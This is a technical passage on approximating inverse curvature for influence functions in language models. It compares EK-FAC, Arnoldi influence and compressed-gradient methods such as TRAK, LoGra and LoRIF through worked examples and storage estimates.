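The smallest possible layer shows the problem. It has one weight, and its input and output gradient are both 2 or both 0, with equal chance. (The sign of the gradient makes no difference, because every quantity here is a square.) The weight's gradient is therefore 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the true value of $G_\ell$ is the average square:

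$$\tfrac12\times4^2+\tfrac12\times0^2=8.$$

K-FAC averages the squared input and the squared output gradient separately. Each average is 2, so K-FAC estimates the curvature as $2\times2=4$. Without damping, halving the curvature doubles this weight's contribution to every influence score.

For larger layers, George and colleagues start from the eigenvectors of the two factors. The factors decompose as $A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top$ and $S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$, where the columns of each $Q$ are eigenvectors and each $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The eigenvectors of $A\otimes S$ are the columns of $Q=Q_A\otimes Q_S$, and each of its eigenvalues is the product of one eigenvalue of $A$ and one of $S$. The $M+P$ eigenvalues of the two factors therefore determine all $MP$ eigenvalues of $A\otimes S$.

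EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors and measures each eigenvalue directly. It takes the pseudo-gradient of the layer, finds its component along each eigenvector, and averages the square:

$$\Lambda_{ii}=\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q^\top(a\otimes g)\big)_i^2\Big],\qquad G_\ell\approx Q\Lambda Q^\top.$$

In the one-weight layer there is only one direction, and the average square along it is 8, the true value.

George and colleagues proved that, for these eigenvectors, this choice of eigenvalues minimises the sum of squared errors over all entries of $G_\ell$. Rotating both $G_\ell$ and its approximation into the eigenvector basis leaves that sum unchanged. In that basis, the approximation is diagonal, so it can match only the diagonal entries of the rotated $G_\ell$, which are the average squares above. EK-FAC is therefore never further from $G_\ell$ than K-FAC by this measure.

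The proof is about $G_\ell$, but influence estimation uses its inverse. George and colleagues point out that a closer match to the matrix does not guarantee a closer match to the inverse times a gradient. The inverse depends mostly on small eigenvalues, which contribute little to the sum of squared errors. The case for using the correction in influence estimation is therefore mainly empirical. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports better influence estimates with the correction than with plain K-FAC, and Hong and colleagues attribute most of K-FAC's error in small digit classifiers to its eigenvalues.

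### What it cannot repair

The eigenvectors still come from $A$ and $S$, and they can point in the wrong directions. Take a layer with two inputs and one output. Half the time the input is $(2,1)$ and the output gradient is 2, and half the time the input is $(2,-1)$ and the output gradient is 0. Only the first case contributes to the true block, but both contribute equally to $A$:

$$G_\ell=\begin{pmatrix}8&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=2.$$

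The true block has an eigenvalue of 10 along $(2,1)$ and 0 along $(1,-2)$. K-FAC uses the two axes as its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 8 and 2. EK-FAC's correction changes nothing, because 8 and 2 are already the average squared gradients along the axes. Both methods miss the off-diagonal entry of 4.

The error can be large in a flat direction. With damping of 1, a unit-length gradient along $(1,-2)$ should have a self-influence of 1, but EK-FAC gives 0.29.

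In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) address a related problem in compressing training gradients. They keep more EK-FAC directions than they need, measure how the gradients' components along them vary together, and use principal component analysis to choose better directions within that set. This improves the choice of what to store, but the method still relies on EK-FAC's curvature estimate.

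### Damping and the solve

Damping makes the plain K-FAC matrix harder to invert, because the simple rule for inverting a single Kronecker product doesn't apply to $A\otimes S+\delta I$, which is a sum of two. Martens and Grosse usually avoided this problem by adding a constant to $A$ and another to $S$, which keeps a single Kronecker product but introduces unwanted cross terms. In their training experiments, this approximation often worked better than exact damping, for reasons they could not fully explain.

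EK-FAC has no such difficulty, because damping only adds $\delta$ to each stored eigenvalue. For a query gradient $V$, again reshaped to match the weight matrix, the solve has three steps:

$$V'=Q_S^\top VQ_A,\qquad V''_{ji}=\frac{V'_{ji}}{\Lambda_{ji}+\delta},\qquad \text{result}=Q_SV''Q_A^\top.$$

Here $\Lambda_{ji}$ is the eigenvalue for the $j$-th eigenvector of $S$ and the $i$-th eigenvector of $A$. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images and text, describes these steps as rotating the gradient, rescaling it and rotating it back. The program never forms the large matrix $Q$.

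For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the solve takes about as much arithmetic as computing that layer's gradient for 27 sequences of 512 tokens. This is far less than thousands of LiSSA steps would take.

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to one tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. The PBRF therefore penalizes weight changes more strongly in layers with higher average curvature. *Concept Influence* (2026), which traces traits such as malice to fine-tuning data, instead used a fixed damping of 0.001.

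Small mistakes in the code can go unnoticed because the output still looks like plausible scores. The formulas printed by Grosse and colleagues swap some of the transposes relative to their definition of the eigenvectors. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) wrote a tutorial with test cases, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, after struggling to check their own implementations. They warn that papers usually flatten a weight matrix by columns and software by rows, which reverses the order of the two factors. Loss functions in standard libraries also include averaging constants that are easy to overlook. With a fixed $\delta$, omitting one changes the strength of the damping relative to the curvature.

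### Storage for one layer

EK-FAC stores two matrices of eigenvectors and one eigenvalue per weight. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this comes to:

| Object | Size | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, for comparison | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67 million |
| Eigenvectors of $A$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 17 million |
| Eigenvectors of $S$ | 16,384 × 16,384 | 268 million |
| Corrected eigenvalues | 16,384 × 4,096 | 67 million |
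| EK-FAC total | | 352 million |
| Full block $G_\ell$ | 67 million × 67 million | $4.5\times10^{15}$ |

The total is 5.25 times the number of weights. At four bytes per number, it takes 1.4 gigabytes, while the full block would take 18 million gigabytes. In general the ratio is

$$\frac MP+\frac PM+1,$$

which is smallest for a square layer. A layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs has the same number of weights but needs only three times as many stored numbers.

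For their model with 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues reduced memory use further by splitting $A$ and $S$ each into two diagonal blocks and ignoring the entries outside the blocks. In the example layer, this would cut the eigenvectors from 285 million numbers to 143 million. They tested the split on a model with 810 million parameters, where it changed the influence scores only slightly.

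### Adapting the method to language models

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for the MLP weights because the MLP layers hold most of the parameters and earlier research had located factual knowledge there. They acknowledge that this probably misses some influence. The scores estimate how the model would respond if only its MLP weights could change, so a training example that acts mainly through attention could score too low.

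Which layers to use is not settled. *Concept Influence* found that attention layers performed similarly to MLP layers and used much less memory. But its experiments traced the effects of fine-tuning, and the result may differ for facts learned in pretraining.

Text also breaks an assumption behind the Kronecker factors. The derivation treats a layer's gradient as a single product $ga^\top$, but an MLP layer applies the same weights to every token. Its gradient for a sequence of $T$ tokens is the sum

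$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_ta_t^\top.$$

The average square of such a sum depends on how the terms are related. It is $T$ times the value for one token if the terms are independent and average to zero, and $T^2$ times if they are identical. For 512 tokens, the two cases differ by a factor of 512. Grosse and colleagues expect the relationship to vary by direction. The terms might be nearly independent across tokens in directions tied to a word's grammatical role, while in directions tied to a document's topic they would be correlated throughout.

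The same difficulty arises in image networks, which apply one filter at many positions. Grosse and Martens handled it in *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) with additional statistical assumptions. Grosse and colleagues doubted that these would hold for transformers and relied on the eigenvalue correction instead. They fit $A$ and $S$ as if every token were an independent sample, then measure the eigenvalues using the pseudo-gradient summed over the whole sequence. Each eigenvalue therefore includes the correlations between tokens along its own eigenvector, but the approximation ignores correlations between different eigenvectors.

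This makes the correction more important for language models than the one-weight example suggests. Fitting takes two passes over the data because the program must compute the eigenvectors before it can measure the average squares along them.

Neither pass has to cover the whole training set. *Concept Influence* fits the factors on 5,000 examples by default and saves them for later runs. Each example has up to 1,536 tokens, so 5,000 examples can supply several million samples for $A$ and $S$. Each sequence supplies only one sample for the eigenvalues. If a component of the gradient followed a normal distribution, 5,000 sequences would be enough to estimate its average square to within about 2 per cent, but rare, very large gradients would make the estimate noisier. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the full fine-tuning set instead, which is feasible because such sets are much smaller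 than a pretraining corpus. It computes EK-FAC with Kronfluence, a software package for influence functions.

### Sharing training gradients between queries

Once the solve is fast, the slowest step is computing a gradient for every candidate training sequence. Grosse and colleagues estimate that scoring an entire pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which was millions of dollars for 2023 models. A naive implementation would incur that cost again for every new query.

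Scoring fewer sequences reduces the computation. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a variant of BM25, a text-search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches and computed influence only for those. But this filter removes any sequence that affects the query without sharing its vocabulary, and those may be the most interesting ones.

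Query batching avoids the filter. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so the program can compute it once, take its dot product with many solved queries, and discard it. This requires holding all the queries in memory at once, and each one is as large as the weights it covers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a later large-scale application of EK-FAC, had the same memory problem.

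Grosse and colleagues solve this problem by compressing the queries. The gradient of a query with $T$ tokens is a sum of $T$ products $g_ta_t^\top$, so its rank is at most $T$, which is usually far below the dimensions of the weight matrix. A matrix of rank $r$ can be stored as two thin matrices with $r$ columns each. The EK-FAC solve generally raises the rank, because it divides each entry by a different eigenvalue. In practice, however, a rank-32 approximation left the scores almost unchanged. For the example layer, a rank-32 query takes 655,000 numbers instead of 67 million, about a hundredth of the space, so hundreds of queries fit in memory.

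Batching works only for queries the researcher has already chosen, so a new query requires another pass over the training data. Heo and colleagues therefore compress and store the training gradients so that later queries can reuse them. They need strong compression because a single uncompressed gradient takes 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, an algorithm called ASTRA uses EK-FAC to speed up a slower, iterative solver similar to LiSSA.

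### Scores by layer and by token

Because EK-FAC treats layers as independent, an influence score is a sum of separate contributions from each layer. The training gradient is also a sum over tokens, which divides the score further:

$$I(z,q)\approx\sum_\ell\sum_t\nabla_\ell L(q)^\top\big(\hat G_\ell+\delta_\ell I\big)^{-1}\nabla_{\ell,t}L(z).$$

Here $\hat G_\ell$ is the EK-FAC approximation of the block for layer $\ell$, and $\nabla_{\ell,t}L(z)$ is the part of that layer's gradient from token $t$. Researchers can use this decomposition to see which parts of a network and which passages of a document account for a high score. The layer scores add up exactly to the total only because the approximation omits interactions between layers.

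The token scores are easy to misread. Each score measures the weight update at a token's position, where the model is predicting the next token. If the phrase "President George Washington" matters because the model learns to predict "George", the high score falls on "President". The update at each position also depends on the rest of the sequence, because its input carries information from earlier tokens and its gradient from later ones. If the network gathers information at punctuation marks, a comma's score may reflect a whole clause. Grosse and colleagues found the scores useful for locating the relevant passage but learned little from the sign of a single token's score.

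They also tried scores that correspond to erasing one token. A token plays two roles in training, as a target to predict and as an input for later predictions. Erasing it as a target means dropping its term from the loss. To estimate the effect for every token at once, move the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that the solved query gives:

$$\theta'=\theta^s+\alpha\,(\hat G+\delta I)^{-1}\nabla\log P(q).$$

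Here $P(q)$ is the probability of the query's output. The score of token $z_t$ is the resulting change in its log-probability, divided by the size of the step:

$$\frac{\log P(z_t\mid z_{<t};\theta')-\log P(z_t\mid z_{<t};\theta^s)}{\alpha}.$$

This takes one forward pass with each set of parameters, however long the sequence is. Erasing a token as an input is harder to define. Grosse and colleagues shrink its embedding, the vector that represents it, and compute the effect with two backward passes.

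On a passage about the composition of water, the simpler scores highlighted the word "of", while the input scores highlighted "water" and the target scores highlighted "hydrogen".

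## What each approximation discards and what it costs

Arnoldi influence and EK-FAC find directions of curvature in different ways and give them different weights. One formula covers both methods:

$$I(z,q)\approx\sum_j\omega_j\,\langle\nabla L(q),v_j\rangle\,\langle\nabla L(z),v_j\rangle.$$

The $v_j$ are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and $\omega_j$ is the weight on each. Exact influence uses the eigenvectors of the Hessian with $\omega_j=1/\lambda_j$, and the gradient dot product sets every weight to 1. Arnoldi gives a weight of $1/\lambda_j$ to the $k$ directions it keeps and 0 to the rest, as *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* describes. Damped EK-FAC gives a weight of $1/(\lambda_j+\delta)$ to every direction in the layers it covers. Its directions come from the Kronecker factors, and its $\lambda_j$ is the average squared gradient along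 each direction.

EK-FAC therefore gives flat directions its largest weights, up to a cap of $1/\delta$, while Arnoldi gives them zero weight.

### A ranking that depends on the weights

Suppose a model has three parameters and the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}100&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0.01\end{pmatrix},$$

so the eigenvectors are the three axes. The query's gradient is $(1,\,1,\,0.1)$, and two training examples have the gradients $a=(10,\,1,\,0)$ and $b=(0,\,0.5,\,0.2)$. Example $a$ has a large component along the steepest axis. Example $b$ and the query both have small components along the flattest one, and the exact inverse multiplies the product of those components by 100.

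| Weighting | Weights on the three axes | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 0.01, 1, 100 | 1.1 | 2.5 | $b$ |
| Damping of 0.001 | 0.01, 1.0, 91 | 1.1 | 2.3 | $b$ |
| Damping of 0.1 | 0.01, 0.91, 9.1 | 1.0 | 0.64 | $a$ |
| Damping of 3.4 | 0.0097, 0.23, 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.12 | $a$ |
| Top two directions only | 0.01, 1, 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | $a$ |
| Gradient dot product | 1, 1, 1 | 11 | 0.52 | $a$ |

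Keeping only the top two directions preserves the exact score for $a$ but reduces the score for $b$ to a fifth of its exact value. With damping, the order of $a$ and $b$ changes at about $\delta=0.024$, a little over twice the smallest eigenvalue.

Grosse and colleagues set each layer's damping to a tenth of its average eigenvalue, a rule that gives 3.4 in this example. The flattest axis then still has the largest weight, but only slightly more than the middle one. The same could happen in a real network, where a few steep directions can dominate the average eigenvalue while most eigenvalues lie near zero. The damping may then exceed most of the eigenvalues, and EK-FAC would give most directions nearly equal weight.

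A damping of 0.1 gives the correct linear estimate for the PBRF with a penalty of that strength, and $a$ matters more under that penalty, so the exact ranking is not necessarily the right one. Arnoldi also ranks $a$ first, but it does so because it holds the parameters fixed along the third axis.

The table gives every method the true eigenvectors. EK-FAC has only approximate ones, and small errors in them matter most for flat directions. Take a direction with 99 per cent of its squared length along the flattest axis and 1 per cent along the steepest. The average curvature along it is

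$$0.99\times0.01+0.01\times100\approx1.01,$$

about a hundred times the curvature of the flat axis. Without damping, its weight falls from 100 to about 1. EK-FAC keeps every direction in its layers, but it can still lose much of what the flat ones contribute.

### Links between layers

EK-FAC sets the curvature between layers to zero, so each of its directions lies within one layer, whereas an Arnoldi direction can involve every weight in the network.

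A model with two layers of one weight each shows the difference. Let the Hessian be

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with a query gradient of $(1,\,0)$ and a training gradient of $(0,\,1)$. The exact influence is −4.7. Increasing the second weight makes it worthwhile to reduce the first, so a training example that acts only on the second layer still affects the query. EK-FAC returns 0 at any damping, because the two gradients have no layer in common.

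With $k=1$, Arnoldi returns +0.26, which has the wrong sign. It keeps the steep direction $(1,\,1)$, with eigenvalue 1.9, and drops the flat direction $(1,\,-1)$, which has eigenvalue 0.1 and contributes −5. Arnoldi therefore preserves links between layers only within the directions it keeps.

EK-FAC also discards any weights outside the layers it covers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that MLP weights contribute proportionally more to influence than attention weights do. This gives some support to the usual choice of MLP layers, although it doesn't make the attention weights irrelevant.

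### The dispute over small eigenvalues

The main objection to Arnoldi is that it keeps the largest eigenvalues of $H$, which contribute least to $H^{-1}$. The truncated inverse is a very poor approximation to the matrix $H^{-1}$. Its worst-case error on a unit vector is $1/|\lambda_{\min}|$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the eigenvalue of $H$ closest to zero, and replacing the whole inverse with zeros would give the same error.

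Schioppa and colleagues reply that the error in the matrix is the wrong thing to measure. Influence functions come from minimising a quadratic that approximates the loss after removing a training example $z$:

$$Q(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta^\top H\theta-\tfrac1N\,\nabla L(z)^\top\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the change in the parameters. Let $Q_k$ be the same quadratic with only the top $k$ eigenvalues of $H$. Their first lemma bounds the difference:

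$$0\le Q(\theta)-Q_k(\theta)\le\tfrac12\,|\lambda_{k+1}|\,\|\theta\|^2.$$

The lower bound assumes that the dropped eigenvalues are not negative. The lemma also shows that an error of size $\varepsilon$ along the next eigenvector raises $Q$ by $\varepsilon^2\lambda_{k+1}/2$, so an error of a given size raises $Q$ less in a flatter direction.

However, the mistakes are not the same size in every direction. If the gradient of $z$ has a component $g_j$ along a dropped eigenvector, the exact solution moves by $g_j/(N\lambda_j)$ along it and Arnoldi doesn't move at all. Putting that error into the lemma gives an increase of

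$$\frac{g_j^2}{2N^2\lambda_j},$$

which grows as the direction gets flatter, unless the gradient component shrinks fast enough to compensate. The reply therefore depends on how $g_j^2$ compares with $\lambda_j$. In the three-parameter example, the ratio $g_j^2/\lambda_j$ for $b$ is 0.25 along the middle axis and 4 along the flattest. Dropping the flattest axis removes 94 per cent of $b$'s self-influence.

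Each eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ of the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ is the average of $g_j^2$, where $g_j$ is the pseudo-gradient's component along the corresponding eigenvector, so $g_j^2/\lambda_j$ averages exactly 1 in every direction with nonzero curvature. If the labels come from the model, high- and low-curvature directions therefore contribute equally to undamped self-influence on average, and keeping 100 directions out of millions preserves very little of it.

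Damping weakens this conclusion because it reduces the average contribution of a direction to $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\delta)$, so the flattest directions contribute little. Scores between different examples may also lose less than self-influence scores, because the products along many flat directions can have either sign and partly cancel.

Schioppa and colleagues also cite a finding by Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao that training updates tend to align with the steepest directions. This suggests that gradient components are largest in those directions, but it does not show that they shrink faster than the eigenvalues in the other directions.

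*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* calculates how many Hessian-vector products a low-rank inverse requires, measuring the error by a quantity equivalent to the increase in $Q$. The number depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. If the $i$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, the number of products grows as the allowed error to the power $-1/(\beta-1)$. Reducing the error tenfold then takes ten times as many products for $\beta=2$ and a hundred times as many for $\beta=1.5$. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, each tenfold reduction adds a fixed number of products. These bounds assume a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

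#### Noise in the flat directions

The second lemma is about noise. Suppose the estimated Hessian is $H+E$, where the error $E$ averages to zero and has no preferred direction. For an inverse-Hessian-vector product $y=H^{-1}u$, the variance of the estimate along an eigenvector $v_j$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j^2}\operatorname{Var}\big(\langle E v_j,\,y\rangle\big).$$

With the same noise in both directions, an eigenvalue of 0.01 produces 10,000 times the variance of an eigenvalue of 1. In the three-parameter example, an error of 0.005 in the smallest eigenvalue changes the score of $b$ to 1.8 or 4.5, depending on its sign. The same error in the middle eigenvalue would change that eigenvalue's contribution by half a per cent.

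This is a better argument for Arnoldi than the first lemma, but it also supports damping. With $\delta=0.1$, the score of $b$ stays between 0.63 and 0.65 under the same error of 0.005. Damping limits the noise but keeps the direction. The truncated method has no noise from that direction, but it ranks $a$ above $b$ no matter how accurate the estimate of $H$ is.

The assumption of equal noise is also doubtful for the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$. No example contributes negative curvature to $G$, so a small average usually means that most examples contribute little, which limits how much the estimate can fluctuate. In the full Hessian, large positive and negative contributions can cancel, so a small average does not limit the fluctuation in this way.

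#### Testing the opposite choice

Schioppa and colleagues also tested the flat directions that the objection favours, by running Arnoldi on $H^{-1}$. They used self-influence to find mislabelled training images for a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, and measured average precision, which is 100 when every mislabelled image ranks above every correctly labelled one. With ten directions, the flat ones scored 91.9 and the steep ones 84.0, but the flat ones had no advantage when a hundred directions were used.

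The result for ten directions fits the objection. The result for a hundred is harder to interpret, because each multiplication by $H^{-1}$ used only 50 steps of LiSSA. After $T$ steps with step size $\alpha$, LiSSA's weight on a direction cannot exceed about $\alpha T$, however flat the direction is. The flattest directions therefore all have nearly the same weight, and Arnoldi iteration cannot separate them, so the test compared steep directions with moderately flat ones.

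On a classifier with 3,000 parameters, Arnoldi with enough directions found mislabelled images better than the exact Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues attribute this to near-zero eigenvalues in the exact Hessian. The result is evidence against inverting those eigenvalues without damping, but it doesn't indicate that truncation works better than damping.

#### When the Hessian has no inverse

In 2023, Schioppa and colleagues defended Arnoldi on different grounds. If some eigenvalues are exactly zero, the undamped formula gives an answer only within the subspace of non-zero curvature, and Arnoldi restricts the calculation to an approximation of that subspace.

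The argument justifies dropping directions with zero curvature, but Arnoldi also drops all but $k$ of the others. For the Gauss-Newton matrix with cross-entropy loss, dropping the zero-curvature directions loses nothing. Moving along one of them leaves the model's predictions on the training data unchanged to first order, so every training gradient has a zero component there. The loss comes from dropping directions with small but non-zero curvature, which the argument does not justify.

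### Costs for a model with 7 billion parameters

The methods also differ in what they store. The table assumes four bytes per number, so one copy of the weights takes 28 gigabytes.

| Cost | Arnoldi | Damped EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | About 200 Hessian-vector products | Two passes over a sample of the data, with two eigendecompositions per layer between them |
| Solve for each query | $k$ gradient components and $k$ divisions | Matrix products in each layer |
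| Storage for the curvature | $k$ copies of the weights | About 3 to 5 copies of the weights it covers |
| The same for 7 billion parameters | 280 GB for $k=10$, 2.8 TB for $k=100$ | 84 to 147 GB if it covers every weight |
| Storage for each training example | $k$ numbers | A full gradient, or none if the program recomputes it |
| The same for 7 billion parameters | 40 bytes for $k=10$, 400 bytes for $k=100$ | 28 GB, or none |

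EK-FAC describes as many directions as there are weights, using the storage that Arnoldi needs for three to five. It can do this because each direction is the Kronecker product of two short vectors, and many directions share the same short vectors. An Arnoldi direction has no such structure, so the program must store every entry. During setup, Arnoldi must also store its whole basis, and 200 vectors would take 5.6 terabytes for this model. Limiting EK-FAC to the MLP layers reduces its storage further.

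For the training examples, however, Arnoldi needs far less storage than EK-FAC. With $k=100$, it can store a million examples in 400 megabytes. A million full gradients would take 28 petabytes, so in practice EK-FAC users recompute them for each new batch of queries.

Arnoldi's records are small but take considerable computation to produce. Forward-mode differentiation requires one pass per direction, so $k=100$ means a hundred passes for every training example, whereas EK-FAC needs one forward and one backward pass. Arnoldi makes its passes over the training data only once. Each later query requires $k$ passes of its own, plus $k$ multiplications for each stored example it is scored against.

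EK-FAC therefore suits a fixed set of queries that a researcher can process together, while Arnoldi suits a collection of examples that many people will query over time. This comparison considers only computing resources, and the hundred numbers Arnoldi keeps per example are of little use if the relevant information was in the directions it dropped.

Fine-tuning can double the cost of the curvature. To trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to its pretraining data, Bao and colleagues treat fine-tuning as if it included a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for moving away from the pretrained weights. The influence of a pretraining example $z$ then requires two inverses:

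$$\nabla L(q,\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top\big(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I\big)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^{\text{pt}}).$$

The labels ft and pt stand for the fine-tuned and pretrained models. Bao and colleagues approximate both Hessians with EK-FAC. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the two sets of factors would take 168 to 294 gigabytes.

### Projecting first and correcting for curvature afterwards

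A third family of methods, compressed-gradient estimators, is meant to keep records small, as Arnoldi does, without computing eigenvectors of the full Hessian. These methods project each training gradient onto a smaller space, store the result, and build a curvature matrix from the stored gradients. Four of them, TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF, differ mainly in how they project the gradients and how they store the curvature.

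#### TRAK

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, begins by treating the model as linear in its parameters. For each training example it takes the gradient $g_i$ of a single model output. In classification, this output is the log-odds that the model gives the correct answer. It then multiplies the gradient by a random matrix $P$ with normally distributed entries, which gives a vector $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$ with $D$ entries. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are these vectors, the estimated effect of removing example $i$ on a query's output is

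$$\ell_i'\,\phi_q^\top\big(\Phi^\top\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi_i,$$

where $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The curvature matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ has $D$ rows. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* identifies it as a Gauss-Newton matrix in the projected space, with no damping and with the second derivatives of the loss set to 1.

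Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analyse a fuller version that keeps the second derivatives $\ell_i''$ in the curvature matrix $K$ and divides the score by

$$1-\ell_i''\,\phi_i^\top K^{-1}\phi_i.$$

This corrects for the example's own contribution to the curvature. When the model is the mean of $N$ measurements, the correction turns the approximate factor of $1/N$ into the exact $1/(N-1)$. *TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* found that leaving out both refinements made little difference. The full TRAK method also averages over several trained models and shrinks small scores towards zero.

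A random projection mixes steep and flat directions, so the curvature correction can no longer rescale them separately. In the three-parameter example, suppose the projection keeps only the direction $(1,\,1,\,1)$, scaled to length 1. The curvature along it is 33.7, almost all from the steepest axis. The flat component that put $b$ first under the exact inverse now has almost no effect, and the scores become 0.23 for $a$ and 0.015 for $b$. Projecting onto three independent directions would recover the exact scores but save no space.

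Tong and colleagues estimate that projecting a model's $d$ parameters down to $D$ dimensions multiplies an example's influence on itself by about $D/d$. It multiplies their upper bound on the example's influence on an unrelated query by about $\sqrt{D/d}$. Keeping one dimension in a hundred therefore makes the self-influence a hundred times smaller and the bound for the unrelated query ten times smaller. Most of the gap between the two remains if it was large enough to begin with.

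They conclude that TRAK can separate very influential examples from unimportant ones but does not preserve the exact ranking. Their main theorems cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples and assume a well-behaved Hessian, so they don't directly establish whether this conclusion holds for large networks.

#### LoGra and TrackStar

The size of TRAK's projection matrix is a problem for large models. Reducing the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs to 4,096 numbers would take a random matrix with 275 billion entries.

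LoGra, which Choe and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves this by projecting the inputs and the output gradients of each layer separately. Let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ the gradient with respect to its output. The projected gradient is

$$\sum_t\big(P_{\text{out}}^\top g_t\big)\big(P_{\text{in}}^\top a_t\big)^\top.$$

If $P_{\text{in}}$ reduces the 4,096 inputs to 32 numbers and $P_{\text{out}}$ reduces the 16,384 outputs to 128, the result again has $32\times128=4{,}096$ entries, and the two random matrices together have only 2.2 million entries. Applying them is equivalent to multiplying the flattened gradient by their Kronecker product, so LoGra saves space in the same way as K-FAC. LoGra also never has to form the full gradient.

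LoGra approximates the curvature of each layer $\ell$ by $\Phi_\ell^\top\Phi_\ell+\delta I$, where the rows of $\Phi_\ell$ are that layer's stored gradients. Like EK-FAC, it therefore ignores interactions between layers. Within a layer, it keeps the full matrix in the projected space and needs no Kronecker approximation of the curvature.

The rows of $\Phi_\ell$ are gradients of the loss on the true labels, so this matrix is closer to the empirical Fisher matrix, although *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls it a Gauss-Newton matrix. The empirical Fisher matrix understates the curvature where the model is confident and correct.

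TrackStar (Chang et al., 2024) also projects gradients from both sides. According to Li et al., it forms a related damped curvature matrix for each layer from the projected gradients. It takes as much space as LoGra at the same projection size.

#### LoRIF

Li and colleagues designed LoRIF to allow larger projections. In LoGra, the storage per example grows in proportion to a layer's projection size $D$, and the curvature matrix grows with the square of $D$. If a layer's projection had 256 by 1,024 entries, $D$ would be about 262,000 and one dense curvature matrix would take 275 gigabytes. Li and colleagues put the practical limit at a $D$ of roughly 100,000 per layer.

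LoRIF compresses each projected gradient further by approximating the $d_2\times d_1$ matrix as a product $uv^\top$ of two thin matrices with $c$ columns each. This reduces storage from $d_1d_2$ numbers to $c(d_1+d_2)$. With $c=1$, the projection with 262,000 entries takes 1,280 numbers, less than a third of what LoGra stores for the smaller 32 by 128 projection.

For a given amount of storage, Li and colleagues got better agreement with retrained models by increasing $D$ than by increasing $c$. Quadrupling $D$ only doubles the storage, while quadrupling $c$ quadruples it. Grosse and colleagues had also used low-rank compression, at rank 32, on query gradients. LoRIF applies it to the training gradients, which are far more numerous.

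To avoid the dense curvature matrix, LoRIF finds the $r$ largest singular values $\sigma_j$ of $\Phi_\ell$ and the corresponding directions. These form the columns of a matrix $V_r$ with $D$ rows, and $\Sigma_r$ is the diagonal matrix of the singular values. A standard identity, the Woodbury formula, then gives the damped inverse:

$$\big(V_r\Sigma_r^2V_r^\top+\delta I\big)^{-1}=\frac1\delta I-\frac1{\delta^2}V_r\Big(\Sigma_r^{-2}+\frac1\delta I\Big)^{-1}V_r^\top.$$

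The program stores only $V_r$ and the singular values. For the larger projection with $r=256$, this takes 0.27 gigabytes instead of 275.

LoRIF's formula weights the $r$ leading directions by $1/(\sigma_j^2+\delta)$ and all the others by $1/\delta$. Arnoldi also singles out the steepest directions, but it gives the others zero weight. With $r=0$, LoRIF becomes the gradient dot product in the projected space, up to a constant factor.

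Treating the remaining directions as flat is safe only if their curvature is small compared with the damping. In the three-parameter example, with no projection and the top two directions kept, a damping of 0.1 gives $b$ a score of 0.65, close to the fully damped value of 0.64. A damping of 0.001 gives $b$ a score of 20.5 instead of 2.3, because the method divides by 0.001 along an axis where the correct divisor is 0.011.

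The four methods compare as follows. The storage figures are for a 7-billion-parameter model whose layers all have 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, at four bytes per number. LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF use the 32 by 128 projection.

| Method | Projection | Curvature matrix | Storage per training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | One random matrix for the whole gradient | $\Phi^\top\Phi$, undamped | $D$ numbers |
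| LoGra | Two random matrices per layer | $\Phi_\ell^\top\Phi_\ell+\delta I$ for each layer | 1.7 MB |
| TrackStar | Two random matrices per layer | A related damped matrix for each layer | 1.7 MB |
| LoRIF | The same, then a rank-$c$ approximation | The top $r$ directions of $\Phi_\ell^\top\Phi_\ell$, plus $\delta I$ | 67 kB for $c=1$ |

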